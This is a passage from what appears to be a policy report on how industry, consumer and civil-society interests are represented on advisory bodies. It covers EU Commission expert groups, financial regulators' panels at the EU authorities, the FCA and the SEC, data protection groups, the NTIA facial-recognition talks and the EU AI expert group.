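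The two sides disagreed on how many groups there were. The department's new web page listed 11, while the Commission's official register listed 38, and officials said the register was out of date. The web page listed 133 members in total, but the industry's share depended on how one counted them.

| Method of counting | Calculation | Industry share |
|---|---|---|
| Financial firms and their associations | 40 of 133 | 30% |
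| All private firms and their associations | 49 of 133 | 37% |
| The same, plus consultancies | 64 of 133 | 48% |
| The same, without national authorities | 64 of 120 | 53% |
| The same, without a group of 18 trade unionists | 64 of 102 | 63% |

Corporate Europe Observatory preferred the figure of 53 per cent. It counted consultancies as industry on the reasonable suspicion that many of them lobby for companies, though not every consultant does. It left out national authorities for the same reason as the 2009 study. By that method, industry's share fell from 84 per cent in 2009 to 73 per cent in May 2011 and then to 53 per cent, so the improvement was probably real. The 63 per cent figure better describes the groups that worked on legislation, because the trade unionists sat in a separate group that held only general discussions.

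The fall in industry's share of seats came too late to have much effect on the main post-crisis laws for banks and derivatives, because industry-heavy groups had already advised on those proposals. The Commission also had few major financial reforms left to draft. Barnier did appoint a more mixed group in 2012 to consider the structure of banks. Its members included the head of BEUC, the European consumer federation, alongside a former chief executive of UniCredit and a finance professor, according to the Bank of Finland's *Members appointed to expert group on reforming the structure*.

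Parliament had more leverage than the campaigners because it helps to set the EU budget. In late 2011 it froze 20 per cent of the Commission's money for expert groups and demanded safeguards against capture, publication of agendas and minutes, and an end to lobbyists and company executives sitting in a personal capacity. Parliament later lifted the freeze but imposed another in 2014, according to Transparency International EU's *Who are the experts?*. The ombudsman also investigated, and in May 2016 the Commission adopted new rules.

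### The 2016 rules

The rules divide members into five types.

| Type | Who they are | Main disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Individuals in a personal capacity, who must act independently and in the public interest | Must declare their interests |
| B | Individuals who represent an interest that several organisations share | They or their employer must join the EU's lobby register |
| C | Organisations, including companies, charities, unions and universities | Must join the lobby register |
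| D | Authorities of EU member states | No declaration of interests |
| E | Other public bodies, such as EU agencies and non-EU governments | No declaration of interests |

The Commission must generally advertise seats for Types A, B and C for at least four weeks. It must also check every Type A applicant for conflicts of interest. If it finds one, it can reject the applicant, restrict what they do in the group, or appoint them as a Type B member instead.

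The Commission had called people with industry ties independent, which made its groups look more neutral than they were. The 2016 rules address this by requiring a conflict check for anyone labelled independent, but the check helps only if officials act on the results. GAO found a different kind of mislabelling in Washington, where agencies called experts "representatives" and so avoided screening them.

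The rules on balanced membership are much weaker. They direct departments to aim, "as far as possible", for balanced representation of relevant knowledge and interests, and they set no maximum for industry. The campaigners ALTER-EU had called for balance between economic and non-economic interests across Types B and C combined in *How to improve troubled 'Expert Groups'* (2016).

A later dispute shows how much discretion this leaves the Commission. In 2022 it set up a group on gas purchasing whose members were all companies, and said the group was balanced because it included both buyers and sellers. In the *Decision on how the European Commission decided on the composition*, the European Ombudsman accepted that only companies could give useful feedback on a computer system built for them, but noted that the group's written mandate was broader and urged the Commission to reconsider the membership.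 Whoever writes a group's mandate can therefore largely decide what counts as balance. This was an extreme case, since the Commission said that only two of its 650 active groups consisted entirely of companies.

### Independent members with bank ties

The conflict rules came under scrutiny after the Commission created a forum in 2019 on the Capital Markets Union, a plan to help savings and investment cross EU borders. Officials selected 28 members from 134 applications and described 12 as independent Type A members and 16 as Type B. A member of the European Parliament complained that several of the 12 had links to financial institutions.

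Officials had noticed the problem themselves. They had scored each Type A applicant from zero to ten for freedom from conflicts of interest, and five of the people they appointed scored zero, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation in case 1777/2020/KR on how the European Commission handled concerns*. This score made up only 10 per cent of an applicant's total, while seniority or academic standing made up 60 per cent. An applicant who scored zero for independence could make up the loss by getting full marks for seniority instead of five-sixths. The weights therefore favoured senior executives, even those with serious conflicts.

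The Commission's rules included none of the three remedies. It relied instead on impartial chairs, consensus decisions, and observers from EU bodies with duties such as consumer protection. The ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found these safeguards too weak. Observers could not help formulate recommendations, and a small minority would struggle to be heard against a large majority with shared interests.

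The Commission's best argument was that the forum adopted a recommendation only if every member agreed. In principle, a single consumer representative could block a proposal that favoured banks. But a member cannot use a veto to make the majority discuss a new proposal, and one who vetoes repeatedly may lose the goodwill needed to win other points. The forum also took no votes, so outsiders cannot compare the voting of members with and without industry ties, as researchers have done for FDA committees.

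In May 2021 O'Reilly made two findings of maladministration. The Commission had failed to follow its own conflict rules, and as a result the forum's real composition differed greatly from the published one. Only seven members could count as independent, while 21 represented interests or were mislabelled. Those 21 included two Type B members who represented consumers and users of financial services, so not all of them spoke for banks. The Commission later drew on the forum's report for its action plan, but the inquiry did not examine whether the five members with conflicts had changed any recommendation.

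The Commission replied that it had never sought a particular split between Type A and Type B members and had needed people with the right technical expertise. It also defended its alternative safeguards. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission handled concerns* (2021), O'Reilly answered that if the split did not matter, the Commission could have appointed the five as Type B members. That answer is convincing because the change would have kept their expertise and let readers see whose interests they might share. O'Reilly upheld both findings in October 2021 but took the matter no further, since the forum had closed and she knew of no wider problem.

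The Commission also declined to change how long it publishes declarations of interests. Citing data protection, it had removed the forum members' declarations from its register when the final report came out in June 2020. O'Reilly suggested keeping such declarations public while lawmakers consider proposals based on a group's advice. In its *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, sent after a new inquiry opened in July 2024, the Commission said it keeps a closed group's other documents online for five years, but not the declarations.

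## Reserved seats and separate consumer panels at financial regulators

The European Commission has wide discretion over who sits on its expert groups, but legislators have given some other financial regulators less. EU law fixes industry's share of the groups that advise the EU's authorities for banking, securities, and insurance and pensions. The UK gives consumers their own panel at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), separate from the panels for firms. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets, must respond publicly to its Investor Advisory Committee.

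| | EU stakeholder groups | FCA Consumer Panel | SEC Investor Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30, of whom 13 represent the industry | 11 at the end of March 2026, all there for consumers | 13 in August 2026, chosen for their knowledge of investors' interests |
| Who appoints them | The authority's board of national supervisors | The FCA | Mainly the SEC |
| What the regulator owes them | Consultation on draft standards and guidelines | Consideration of their views, and published responses from time to time | A prompt public assessment of every recommendation |

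The best evidence that any of these bodies changed a rule comes from the SEC. That may be because the SEC's duty to respond to its committee leaves a written record, not because the committee has more influence than the others. The record also shows that the SEC postponed or rejected much of what the committee wanted.

### Thirty seats at the EU authorities

When the EU was designing the groups, the consumer federation BEUC (2010) objected that a promise of balance "could mean anything". It asked that no single interest hold a majority, that users of financial services get at least a third of the seats, and that consumer representatives get at least five.

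The current law guarantees only part of this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1095/2010* (2010), as amended in 2019, reserves 13 of the 30 places at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for representatives of financial market participants, according to the text published by Better Regulation, a legal database. Another 13 go to representatives of employees, consumers, other users and small businesses, and four go to independent academics. Industry therefore can't win a vote alone, but it needs only three of the academics to reach a majority of 16.

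The 2019 reform raised industry's share of seats in ESMA's stakeholder group from 33 to 43 per cent and cut the academics' share from 27 to 13 per cent. Finextra's *ESMA appoints new stake holder members* lists ten market participants in the group that took office in January 2014, along with eight academics, five users, four consumer representatives, two employees and one small business.

Better Finance, which represents individual savers, complained in *EU Citizens as Users sidelined in favour of Financial Industry* (2020) that the reform had reduced the quotas for consumers and academics in favour of industry and professional associations. The complaint is clearly right about academics. Whether it is right about consumers depends on the appointments. The seats for employees, consumers, users and small businesses rose from 12 to 13 in total, but the law does not fix how many of them must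 go to consumers. A "user" of financial services can also be a company that borrows or invests, and its interests may differ from a household's. An authority could therefore fill all 13 seats and still appoint fewer than the five consumer representatives BEUC wanted.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which covers the banking authority, requires "adequate compensation" for members who represent non-profit organisations and excludes industry representatives from it. A consumer association can therefore recover some of the cost of sending a specialist, which it could not do in the Commission's expert groups. The wording fits academics less well, because they sit as independent experts and do not represent an organisation.

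The groups also have some control over their agendas. Members elect their own chair, whom the European Parliament may question. The securities group meets at least four times a year, and ESMA must consult it on technical standards and most guidelines unless the matter is too urgent. The group can also give unsolicited advice or ask ESMA to investigate an alleged breach of EU law, according to ESMA's *SMSG* page. But ESMA's board chooses the members, and ESMA announced in 2020 that the board had selected 30 from 130 eligible applicants.

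If members can't agree, the amended law lets a third of them, or the members representing one group of stakeholders, issue a separate opinion. Consumer representatives who fail to persuade the others can therefore still put their case to the authority and the public, which gives the majority a reason to make concessions to get a joint text.

There is little evidence that the groups change decisions. In one promising case, ESMA began an investigation into exchange-traded funds (investment funds whose shares trade like company stock) after the securities group proposed it, according to ESMA's *Summary of Conclusions* (2012), the minutes of a September 2012 meeting. The group thus affected what ESMA investigated, which officials usually decide, but the minutes do not show whether the investigation led to different rules. The group's own end-of-term report, ESMA's *SMSG* (2024), is meant to inform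 the public about its functioning and output, but a list of opinions would not show that ESMA followed them. Banks, investors and consumer groups also answer ESMA's public consultations, so even when a draft changes as the group recommended, someone else may have persuaded ESMA.

### A separate panel for consumers at the FCA

The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the FCA to maintain a panel that represents consumers, including small businesses. The FCA recruits the panel's members through open competition, though the Treasury must approve the appointment or dismissal of the chair. Firms have at least three panels of their own. The FCA's website lists a Practitioner Panel, a Smaller Business Practitioner Panel and a Markets Practitioner Panel, as well as panels on stock market listings and cost-benefit analysis. Because the consumer panel is separate from these, firms can't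 outvote its members or edit what it writes.

The Consumer Panel's main advantage is early access. According to the Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the panel meets twice in most months, FCA staff present their work to it, and it reports its main concerns to the FCA's board every month. Much of its advice comes before a formal consultation, when officials are less committed to a particular text.

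The panel also has an annual research budget, so it need not rely entirely on evidence from firms or the FCA. It used some of this money to work with the polling company YouGov on "targeted support", a new service in which firms offer suggestions designed for groups of similar customers. Only 30 per cent of consumers knew which product or service they needed when they began making a financial decision, and most of those studied felt targeted support would be too general to help them. The panel recommended that firms consider events such as divorce or inheritance when defining the groups, and always disclose how they earn money from the service.

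In the year to March 2026 the panel submitted 41 formal consultation responses, 30 of them to the FCA, on subjects from mortgages to cryptoassets. The annual report gives no total for the panel's budget or staff, which makes it hard to compare its resources with those of the firms' panels.

The panel's claims of influence are plausible but hard to check. The panel reports that the FCA took its feedback into account in developing Firm Checker, a tool that helps people find out whether a financial firm is genuine. It also welcomed an increase in the deposit protection limit to £120,000, having argued for a higher limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which sets that limit, had first proposed £110,000 and raised the figure after consultation. But the panel was one of many respondents, and it normally advises a different regulator.

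Other advice has had less visible effect. The panel complains that FCA consultations are often geared towards industry, and is still pressing for a more accessible format. Its annual report does not record whether the FCA accepted any of its recommendations on targeted support, which has since become a regulated activity.

The law allows the FCA to leave such questions open. The FCA must consider the panels' representations and publish responses "from time to time", but it need not answer each one. It does sometimes reply formally to a panel, as it did in July 2026 to the annual report of its Cost Benefit Analysis Panel. If it responded similarly to each of the Consumer Panel's main recommendations, outsiders could distinguish advice it rejected from advice it never seriously considered.

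Regulators and the financial ombudsman, who work together on problems that affect several of them, have recently agreed to attend meetings of the statutory consumer and industry panels twice a year, according to the FCA's *Wider Implications Framework Annual Report 2025/2026*. This gives the panels access to more of the regulatory system, which could help with issues such as compensation, where the FCA controls only some of the rules.

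### The SEC's duty to answer

Congress created the Investor Advisory Committee after the 2008 financial crisis so that investors could be heard in the SEC's deliberations, as then SEC chair Gensler explained in *SEC Chair Gensler Speaks Before the Investor Advisory Committee*. The U.S. Code's *§ 78pp. Investor Advisory Committee* requires 10 to 20 members who represent individual and institutional investors. Three more seats are for a state securities regulator, a representative of senior citizens, and the Investor Advocate, an official who speaks for investors inside the SEC.

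"Investor" is as broad a category as "user" is in the EU. Under the statute, members may represent the interests of registered investment companies, such as mutual funds. A fund manager invests on behalf of savers but also charges them fees, so it has an interest on both sides of a debate about fund costs. Congress did bar employees of issuers, the companies that sell shares or bonds to investors, from serving as chair or vice chair.

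The committee is also exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Its chair can call a meeting without an official's approval, and the SEC must supply any staff the chair considers necessary. The drawback of the exemption is that nobody can use the Act's balance requirement to challenge the committee's membership, as opponents of the new vaccine panel did with that panel. Members are entitled to daily pay and travel expenses, but the Investor Advocate called them volunteers in her 2025 report to Congress, so the pay may matter little in practice.

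The most unusual provision requires the SEC to "promptly issue a public statement" each time the committee submits a finding or recommendation. The statement must assess the finding or recommendation and disclose any action the SEC intends to take, but the SEC does not have to agree with the committee or act on its advice.

The SEC Investor Advocate's June 2016 report to Congress shows how this duty worked in the committee's first years. It covers 13 sets of recommendations, including these six.

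| Recommendation | Date | Position in June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Make brokers put retail clients' interests first when giving personal advice | November 2013 | SEC chair agreed, but no rule proposed |
| Do not test wider minimum price steps in share trading | January 2014 | SEC approved a two-year test |
| Set tighter limits on crowdfunding investments | April 2014 | Adopted in October 2015 |
| Make brokers act impartially in handling shareholder votes | October 2014 | No response |
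| Complete share trades within one day instead of three | February 2015 | SEC chair supported two days |
| Show investors their fund costs in dollars | April 2016 | No response |

The crowdfunding case is the strongest evidence of influence. Crowdfunding lets small companies raise money from many people online, and Congress wanted to limit how much each person could lose. The SEC first proposed basing the limit on an investor's income or net worth, whichever was higher. The committee wanted it based on the lower figure. For someone with an income of $120,000 and a net worth of $900,000, this change would reduce the 10 per cent limit from $90,000 to $12,000. The SEC switched to the lower figure and said it found the concerns of the committee and other commenters persuasive.

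In this case, the SEC had a draft before the committee gave its advice, the final rule moved in the direction the committee recommended, and the SEC credited the committee in writing. The SEC also credited other commenters, so it might have made the change without the committee. In 2020, it adopted amendments that returned to the higher figure.

The SEC rejected much of the rest of the crowdfunding package. For example, the committee wanted online platforms to publish the sources they used for background checks on companies, but the SEC replied that this could help potential fraudsters evade the checks. Readers can assess that reason even if they disagree with it. The SEC also acknowledged the committee's fear that wider price steps would raise retail investors' trading costs, but approved the test anyway.

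The requirement to respond "promptly" has proved weak. Three of the 13 sets of recommendations had no response by June 2016. One was only two months old, but the recommendation on shareholder votes had gone unanswered for twenty months. The committee had worried that companies could see early results while people campaigning against management could not. Some of the responses that the Investor Advocate counted were speeches, a public discussion or staff reports, which did not settle whether the SEC accepted the advice.

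A regulator that is slow to act on a recommendation may still adopt it. At a later committee meeting, Gensler noted that the SEC had finalised a shorter settlement cycle, which the committee had recommended nearly nine years before, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC): Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, notes by the securities industry association SIFMA. After so long, the recommendation does little to explain the timing, but it may have helped keep a one-day cycle under consideration while the industry was working towards a two-day one.

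It has also become harder to check whether the SEC responds to the committee's recommendations. In 2016 the Investor Advocate summarised the recommendations and the SEC's responses in every report to Congress. The contents pages of the SEC's *Report on Activities* (2024) and *Report on Activities* (2025) list no such summary. A duty to respond is much less useful if outsiders have to search years of speeches and rule documents to find the response.

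### New members and an empty seat in 2026

The SEC has replaced most of the committee since September 2025, and the eight new appointees make up more than 60 per cent of its current members. The four people appointed that September included a senior manager at the fund company Vanguard and a fellow of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, according to the SEC. In June 2026 the SEC added a law professor, a corporate lawyer, a former investment manager at a brokerage firm, and a former Accenture executive who represents senior citizens, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Adds 4 Members to Investor Advisory Committee* (2026).

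Before the June appointments, the committee had nine members. One was Ohio's securities commissioner, who evidently holds the seat for state regulators. That left eight general members, two fewer than the statute requires. The Investor Advocate left in January, and the SEC's *Investor Advisory Committee* page still listed her seat as vacant in August. An appointing authority can therefore weaken a body that Congress has protected by statute if it leaves seats unfilled.

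New appointments did not stop the committee from opposing an SEC proposal to let public companies report their results every six months instead of every quarter. A draft recommendation for the committee's June meeting opposed the change because it would widen the information gap between large institutions and ordinary investors, according to Free Writings' *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Issues Draft Recommendation Opposing Shift to Optional Semi-Annual* (2026). The SEC's page now lists a recommendation on the subject. The draft predates the June appointees, so it is little evidence about them, but the four members who joined in September had been on the committee for months. The draft's position also matched investor opinion, at least in a survey covered by Sagalow (2026) in *62% of investors oppose SEC proposal to reduce public company quarterly reports*.

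### One mixed body or separate panels

A mixed body can stop a consumer proposal before it reaches the regulator, as happened at another SEC committee, which advised on the structure of the stock market. Its subcommittee on customer issues wanted the SEC to survey retail investors regularly about their confidence and concerns, but the full committee rejected the proposal nine to seven (Better Markets' *SEC Committee Reaches a New Low by Voting Against Recommendation*). Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, blamed conflicts of interest. Members might have had other reasons, such as cost, but a separate investor panel could have sent the proposal to the SEC regardless. The Investor Advocate's office began quarterly investor surveys in 2024, so the idea was evidently workable.

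Separate panels can also make suggestions that a mixed group would probably weaken. The FCA is looking for ways to let consumers take more financial risk, in the hope of promoting growth. Its Consumer Panel has suggested that firms should bear more risk too, for example by being more lenient with customers who get into difficulty. Bank representatives would have had good reason to object to including that suggestion in a joint report.

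The case for a mixed body is that its members have to answer each other. A consumer representative may learn that a proposed warning would confuse customers, or a bank may have to admit that a rule would cost less than it had claimed. Local officials on the FCC's broadband committee had few seats but got many of their changes by arguing for them in meetings. If both sides endorse a recommendation, the regulator learns more than it would from separate letters in which each side took its predictable position. With separate panels, officials weigh the two sides' evidence themselves, often in private, and neither side sees how they did it.

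The FCA's panels have found a partial remedy in working together when their interests overlap. The Consumer Panel and two of the firms' panels sent a joint response to a consultation on financial education and skills, and the Consumer Panel has offered to work with the others on consumer risk. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator has a single panel, whose members include a retailers' representative and a member of the Consumer Panel (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The shared member can carry arguments between the two panels, but the arrangement may not last because the FCA is absorbing the payments regulator.

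Published dissent gives a mixed body some of the clarity of a separate panel. In March 2024, the Investor Advocate and another member of the SEC's investor committee each published a dissent from a recommendation on the digital techniques brokers use to influence customers. In December 2025, John Gulliver, one of the new appointees, dissented when the committee called for guidance on what companies should disclose about AI. The SEC can see from these statements where its advisers disagree, but writing a dissent takes time and expertise. The right to a separate opinion in the EU is therefore most useful to consumer members if the authorities also pay them properly.

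## Advisory groups on data protection and privacy

The evidence on data protection advisers is thinner than the evidence on drug or finance advisers. It consists mostly of documented episodes, with no statistics on members' votes like those for the FDA's committees. Official papers show fairly well who served on the groups and what critics objected to, but contain little about whether the advice changed any law.

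### The Commission's expert group of 2008

In June 2008 the European Commission invited applications for a small expert group to consider changes to the EU's 1995 directive on data protection, on which member states had based their privacy laws. *Proposition de résolution européenne* (Haenel, 2009), a draft resolution for the French Senate, reproduces the group's mandate and the minutes of its only meeting. Members were to identify new problems and propose answers, serving unpaid and in a personal capacity for a renewable one-year term. The Commission set the agenda and chaired the meetings, which it held in English without interpreters.

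Liebgott's parliamentary question, *Question écrite n° 45834*, lists all five members and their employers. Agence Europe (2008), a Brussels news service, gives the nationalities of the first four.

| Member | Employer | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Fleischer | Google | American |
| David Hoffman | Intel | American |
| Henriette Tielemans | Covington & Burling, a US law firm | Belgian |
| Christopher Kuner | Hunton & Williams, a US law firm | German |
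| Jacob Kohnstamm | The Dutch data protection authority, as chairman | Dutch |

Employees of US technology companies therefore held 40 per cent of the seats. Critics put the share at 80 per cent by including the two lawyers, whose firms, Liebgott argued, mainly defended the interests of American companies. How closely each lawyer was tied to those interests depends on their clients, and the mandate had no rule on disclosing clients. Nobody on the group represented consumers or privacy campaigners.

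The main objector was Alex Türk, a French senator who headed France's data protection authority and the Article 29 group, which brought together the EU's 27 national authorities. Türk told a Senate committee on 3 February 2009 that every other authority except the UK's agreed with him. He also had an institutional stake, because the Commission was seeking advice on privacy law from outside the group he chaired, although Kohnstamm was that group's vice-chairman.

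Some critics weakened their case by arguing about members' nationality. Grossetête (2009), in *Composition of a group of experts*, told the Commission that only one member came from Europe. The French government, replying to Remiller in *Question écrite n° 44232*, counted three EU nationals and two Americans. Kuner told ClickZ in *European Commission Disbands Privacy Group* that he had taken part as an expert in European data protection law, not to represent any interest, and that it was unfortunate to pigeonhole experts by nationality. This answers the objection about nationality well, but it does not address objections about members' clients.

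Türk also said that Kohnstamm had clashed over the agenda with the "American experts", who had consulted each other beforehand. The minutes of the meeting, held on 4 December 2008, mention no dispute. Members agreed to start with how the law worked in practice, including the notices companies had to file with regulators and the idea of a single lead regulator. Multinational companies stood to save money from changes to both. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, ended the general duty to file notices and introduced lead regulators. The group met once and wrote no report, so it is very unlikely to have caused these changes.

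The Commission closed the group at the end of January 2009, before its second meeting. A spokesman for Jacques Barrot, the commissioner responsible, denied that anyone had pressured Barrot and said Barrot wanted a broader consultation, according to a European Voice report that ARMA in Europe reposted as *Commission dismantles data watchdog* (2009). But in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said the Commission acted after French authorities had complained to Barrot about the group's members.

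The French government had a reason to claim credit, but its account fits the timing better. The Commission had planned up to a year of work but abandoned it within two months. On 23 January Barrot had written to Türk that the group would not continue beyond the launch of the wider consultation. The Commission then removed the list of members from its website without announcing the closure, and organised two conferences instead.

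### Police and telecoms companies on data retention

Industry held a smaller share of another Commission group, but the Commission screened its members for their attitude to the law they were advising on. Under the Data Retention Directive of 2006, telecoms companies had to keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years so that police could use them to investigate serious crime. The directive's preamble listed who should advise on it and left out civil society. The Commission followed that list when it set up the group in 2008, and it set up a successor in 2013. The maximum numbers below come from the Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 March 2008* (2008) and *Commission Decision of 18.4.2013 on setting up an experts group* (2013).

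| Category | Seats, 2008 group | Seats, 2013 group |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement, including Europol | 10 | 8 |
| Telecoms industry associations | 8 | 5 |
| Data protection authorities | 5 | 5 |
| Members of the European Parliament | 2 | 0 |
| Other experts and interests | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 20 |

ALTER-EU's *A Year of Broken Promises* (2013) put the corporate share of the second group at 100 per cent. That figure covers only seven members because it excludes public officials, as did ALTER-EU's count of the finance groups. If every seat was filled, those seven made up 35 per cent of the whole group, less than the police share of 40 per cent.

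The complaint is stronger for the two open seats, which could have gone to privacy campaigners. One went to Gerald McQuaid, a senior manager at Vodafone, whom the Commission's register listed only as chair of a technical standards committee. The other went to Kuner, who had moved to another American law firm. The register listed him as serving in a personal capacity, although he also chaired a privacy task force for the International Chamber of Commerce. The Commission had agreed with Parliament in September 2012 to stop appointing lobbyists in a personal capacity, and ALTER-EU considered Kuner's appointment a breach.

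Police and telecoms companies had partly different interests, since the companies had to store the data and had good reason to keep that duty cheap and narrow. But neither was likely to ask whether the directive should exist. The Commission openly discouraged that question in its 2013 call for applications by seeking "a genuine commitment to efficient and effective implementation of the Data Retention Directive".

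The first group included the police and the industry but no campaigners. AK Vorrat (2013), a German campaign against data retention, reported that the Commission refused its request in November 2010 to admit civil society, and that an informal request the next year also failed. The Commission could reply that the group's job was to improve how the law worked, and that critics had been heard elsewhere. The European Commission's 2011 evaluation describes two conferences and a questionnaire that drew about 70 replies from regulators, companies, campaigners and academics. But the first group's tasks had included helping with that evaluation.

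In April 2014, less than a year after the Commission created the second group, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive because it interfered too much with people's privacy, the issue the Commission had steered its advisers away from. A campaigner on the group might have raised the problem without changing anything, since data protection authorities had five seats and critics had already published their objections. Still, choosing advisers for their commitment to a law is better evidence of stacking by the Commission than of capture by telecoms companies.

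### Advice on the GDPR and the UK's new code panels

The Commission's later group on the GDPR has a wider remit. It identifies problems with the law from the perspective of stakeholders including businesses and citizens, according to Europalov's *Multistakeholder expert group to support the application of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*. It also advises on some of the detailed rules made under the law before the Commission submits them to a formal committee, so its members can see some drafts early, as Britain's FCA Consumer Panel does.

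The group's output depends heavily on what the Commission asks. For its 2024 report on the GDPR, the European Commission (2023) sent members a questionnaire on how people had used their rights, such as the rights to have data erased, move it to another service or object to its use, and asked for figures where possible. Companies can count these requests because they receive them, whereas a consumer group mostly hears from people whose requests went wrong. A mixed membership does not remove the companies' advantage, although a consumer group can at least explain what their totals leave out.

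The UK has chosen temporary panels instead of a standing group. The Information Commissioner, the country's data protection regulator, writes codes of practice on subjects such as direct marketing, data sharing and online services for children. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a panel must consider the draft of each new code or amendment, according to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet*. The duty took effect on 20 August 2025, according to the law firm Magrath's guide, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

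The commissioner chooses the panel. The amended statute, in *The Information Commissioner* (2018), requires the panel to include experts in the subject and people the code is likely to affect, or their representatives. A marketing code affects both the companies that must follow it and the people who receive the marketing, so the commissioner could satisfy this rule with very few consumers. The wording is as open to interpretation as "user" is in the EU's financial regulators' groups.

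The best safeguard is that the commissioner must publish the draft code and announce the panel before the panel starts work. Outsiders can then see what changed between the draft and the final code, which they could not do for most of the Commission's groups. The drawback is that the panel starts after officials have settled on a text. The panel's advice will also soon go to a board with shared responsibility, which was due to replace the single commissioner later in 2026, according to Markson (2026), in *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs*.

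### The American talks on facial recognition

From February 2014, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, brought companies and privacy groups together to write a code on commercial facial recognition. The talks were a negotiation open to anyone, not a standing committee with members appointed by the NTIA. The agency's head described it as a neutral convener that took care not to substitute its judgment for that of the participants (Strickling (2016), in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Strickling at Internet Society's InterCommunity 2016*).

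These rules made stacking almost impossible, but they did not give the two sides equal power. Adopting the code was voluntary, though the Federal Trade Commission could hold a company to a public promise to follow it, as the NTIA explained in its ground rules. The NTIA also acknowledged that "companies are unlikely to adopt a code about which they have serious reservations", a remark the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) quoted in 2012. Companies therefore had a practical veto, since a code that none of them adopted would bind nobody, while privacy groups could only withhold their approval.

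Meetings open to anyone also drew an uneven turnout. At the NTIA's first privacy meeting in 2012, part of an earlier set of talks, about 75 per cent of attendees came from industry and 12 per cent were advocates, according to Next TV's *Privacy Stakeholders Air Public Differences*.

The facial-recognition talks broke down over consent. Privacy groups wanted companies to get people's permission before identifying them by their faces, at least in many settings. They put forward what they considered the easiest case, in which an unknown company identifies by name a person walking down a public street. Industry participants would not accept a consent rule even there, or agree on any other concrete situation that required one. On 16 June 2015, after 16 months, all nine advocates who had taken part throughout the talks withdrew. They explained why in EFF's *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial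 recognition process* (2015).

Microsoft and Google already had customers opt in, but one advocate said Microsoft opposed making this an industry standard, and that Google seemed to do the same through its trade association, NetChoice (Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates Quit Talks Over Industry Use of ‘Faceprints’*). Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, another of the nine, complained that the associations were less protective of privacy than the companies they represented. An association has to keep all its members happy, including any that enrol people automatically, so it may defend the practices of its least careful members. Giving seats to individual companies might have made the industry side more divided.

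### What the walkout achieved

The process lost some of its authority when the privacy groups left. *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* reports that Bedoya described what remained to CIO as an "industry" stakeholder process. When the talks ended in June 2016, the NTIA claimed only that "a group of stakeholders" had reached consensus, and its spokeswoman said such processes were strongest when all interested parties took part.

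But the walkout also removed the main obstacle to a deal. NetChoice said the groups' absence "won't stop us" from writing a code, and predicted agreement on transparency, notice, security and control over sharing (Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy groups quit US talks* (2015)). The NTIA's record, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, lists eleven meetings before the walkout, which produced no code, while the remaining participants needed only three more to produce one.

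The resulting guidelines look much like what NetChoice predicted. Companies should take reasonable security measures, and are "encouraged" to let people control the sharing of their facial data with unaffiliated firms and to offer a way to raise concerns, according to Proskauer's *NTIA Multistakeholder Process Finalizes General Privacy Guidelines for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016). The guidelines do not recommend that companies get consent before enrolling a face. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) pointed out that they also do not encourage companies to let people correct or delete their data. The guidelines exempt security and law enforcement uses, as well as counting or profiling customers without identifying them (Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*).

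If the advocates had stayed, they might have won a line on deletion, and their objections in the room could have made it harder for anyone to claim consensus. They would probably not have won a consent rule. Grant (2015) argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* that companies had no incentive to accept any limit on their business. That seems right, because companies could carry on as before if the talks failed. Staying would also have associated the groups with whatever the talks produced.

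Leaving made more sense as a way to take the argument to legislators and voters. Bedoya advised people who wanted better privacy laws to go to their state capitols instead of Washington, and the Consumer Federation cited the weak guidelines as an argument for legislation. A walkout depends on legislators or voters taking up the cause, since the remaining participants have little reason to. The FCC likewise went ahead with its limits on small-cell fees after two city officials had quit its broadband work.

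Türk achieved much more without anyone resigning. As head of the EU's privacy regulators, he had direct access to the commissioner, and the Commission would have struggled to reform data protection law against the opposition of the authorities that enforced it. The NTIA could finish its guidelines without the privacy groups because its rules let the remaining participants declare a consensus. A forum could instead require support from each side before publishing a joint text. A walkout would then block publication, but companies could use the same rule to block anything they disliked.

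## Drafting the EU's AI ethics guidelines and general-purpose AI code

The European Commission has twice used multistakeholder forums to write texts on AI, and it kept more control over them than the NTIA had over its facial-recognition talks. Both texts were complete before the Commission appointed the AI Act's permanent advisory bodies on 1 June 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts*, 2026). The first forum dropped absolute prohibitions from its ethics guidelines in 2019, but EU law later banned some of those practices. In the second forum, companies that develop AI models met the drafters in workshops closed to other participants. The companies got some of the changes they wanted, but the final rule on outside testing of their models was stricter than industry had asked for.

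### Who sat on the High-Level Expert Group

In June 2018 the Commission chose 52 people from about 500 applicants for its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. They included employees of BMW, Bayer, Google and IBM, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. The Commission asked the group for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment.

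When members left, the Commission replaced them from a reserve list, where possible with people of a similar background. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists 50 members in the final group: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Industry therefore held 46 per cent of the seats, or 50 per cent excluding the public bodies, which campaigners also excluded when they counted the finance groups.

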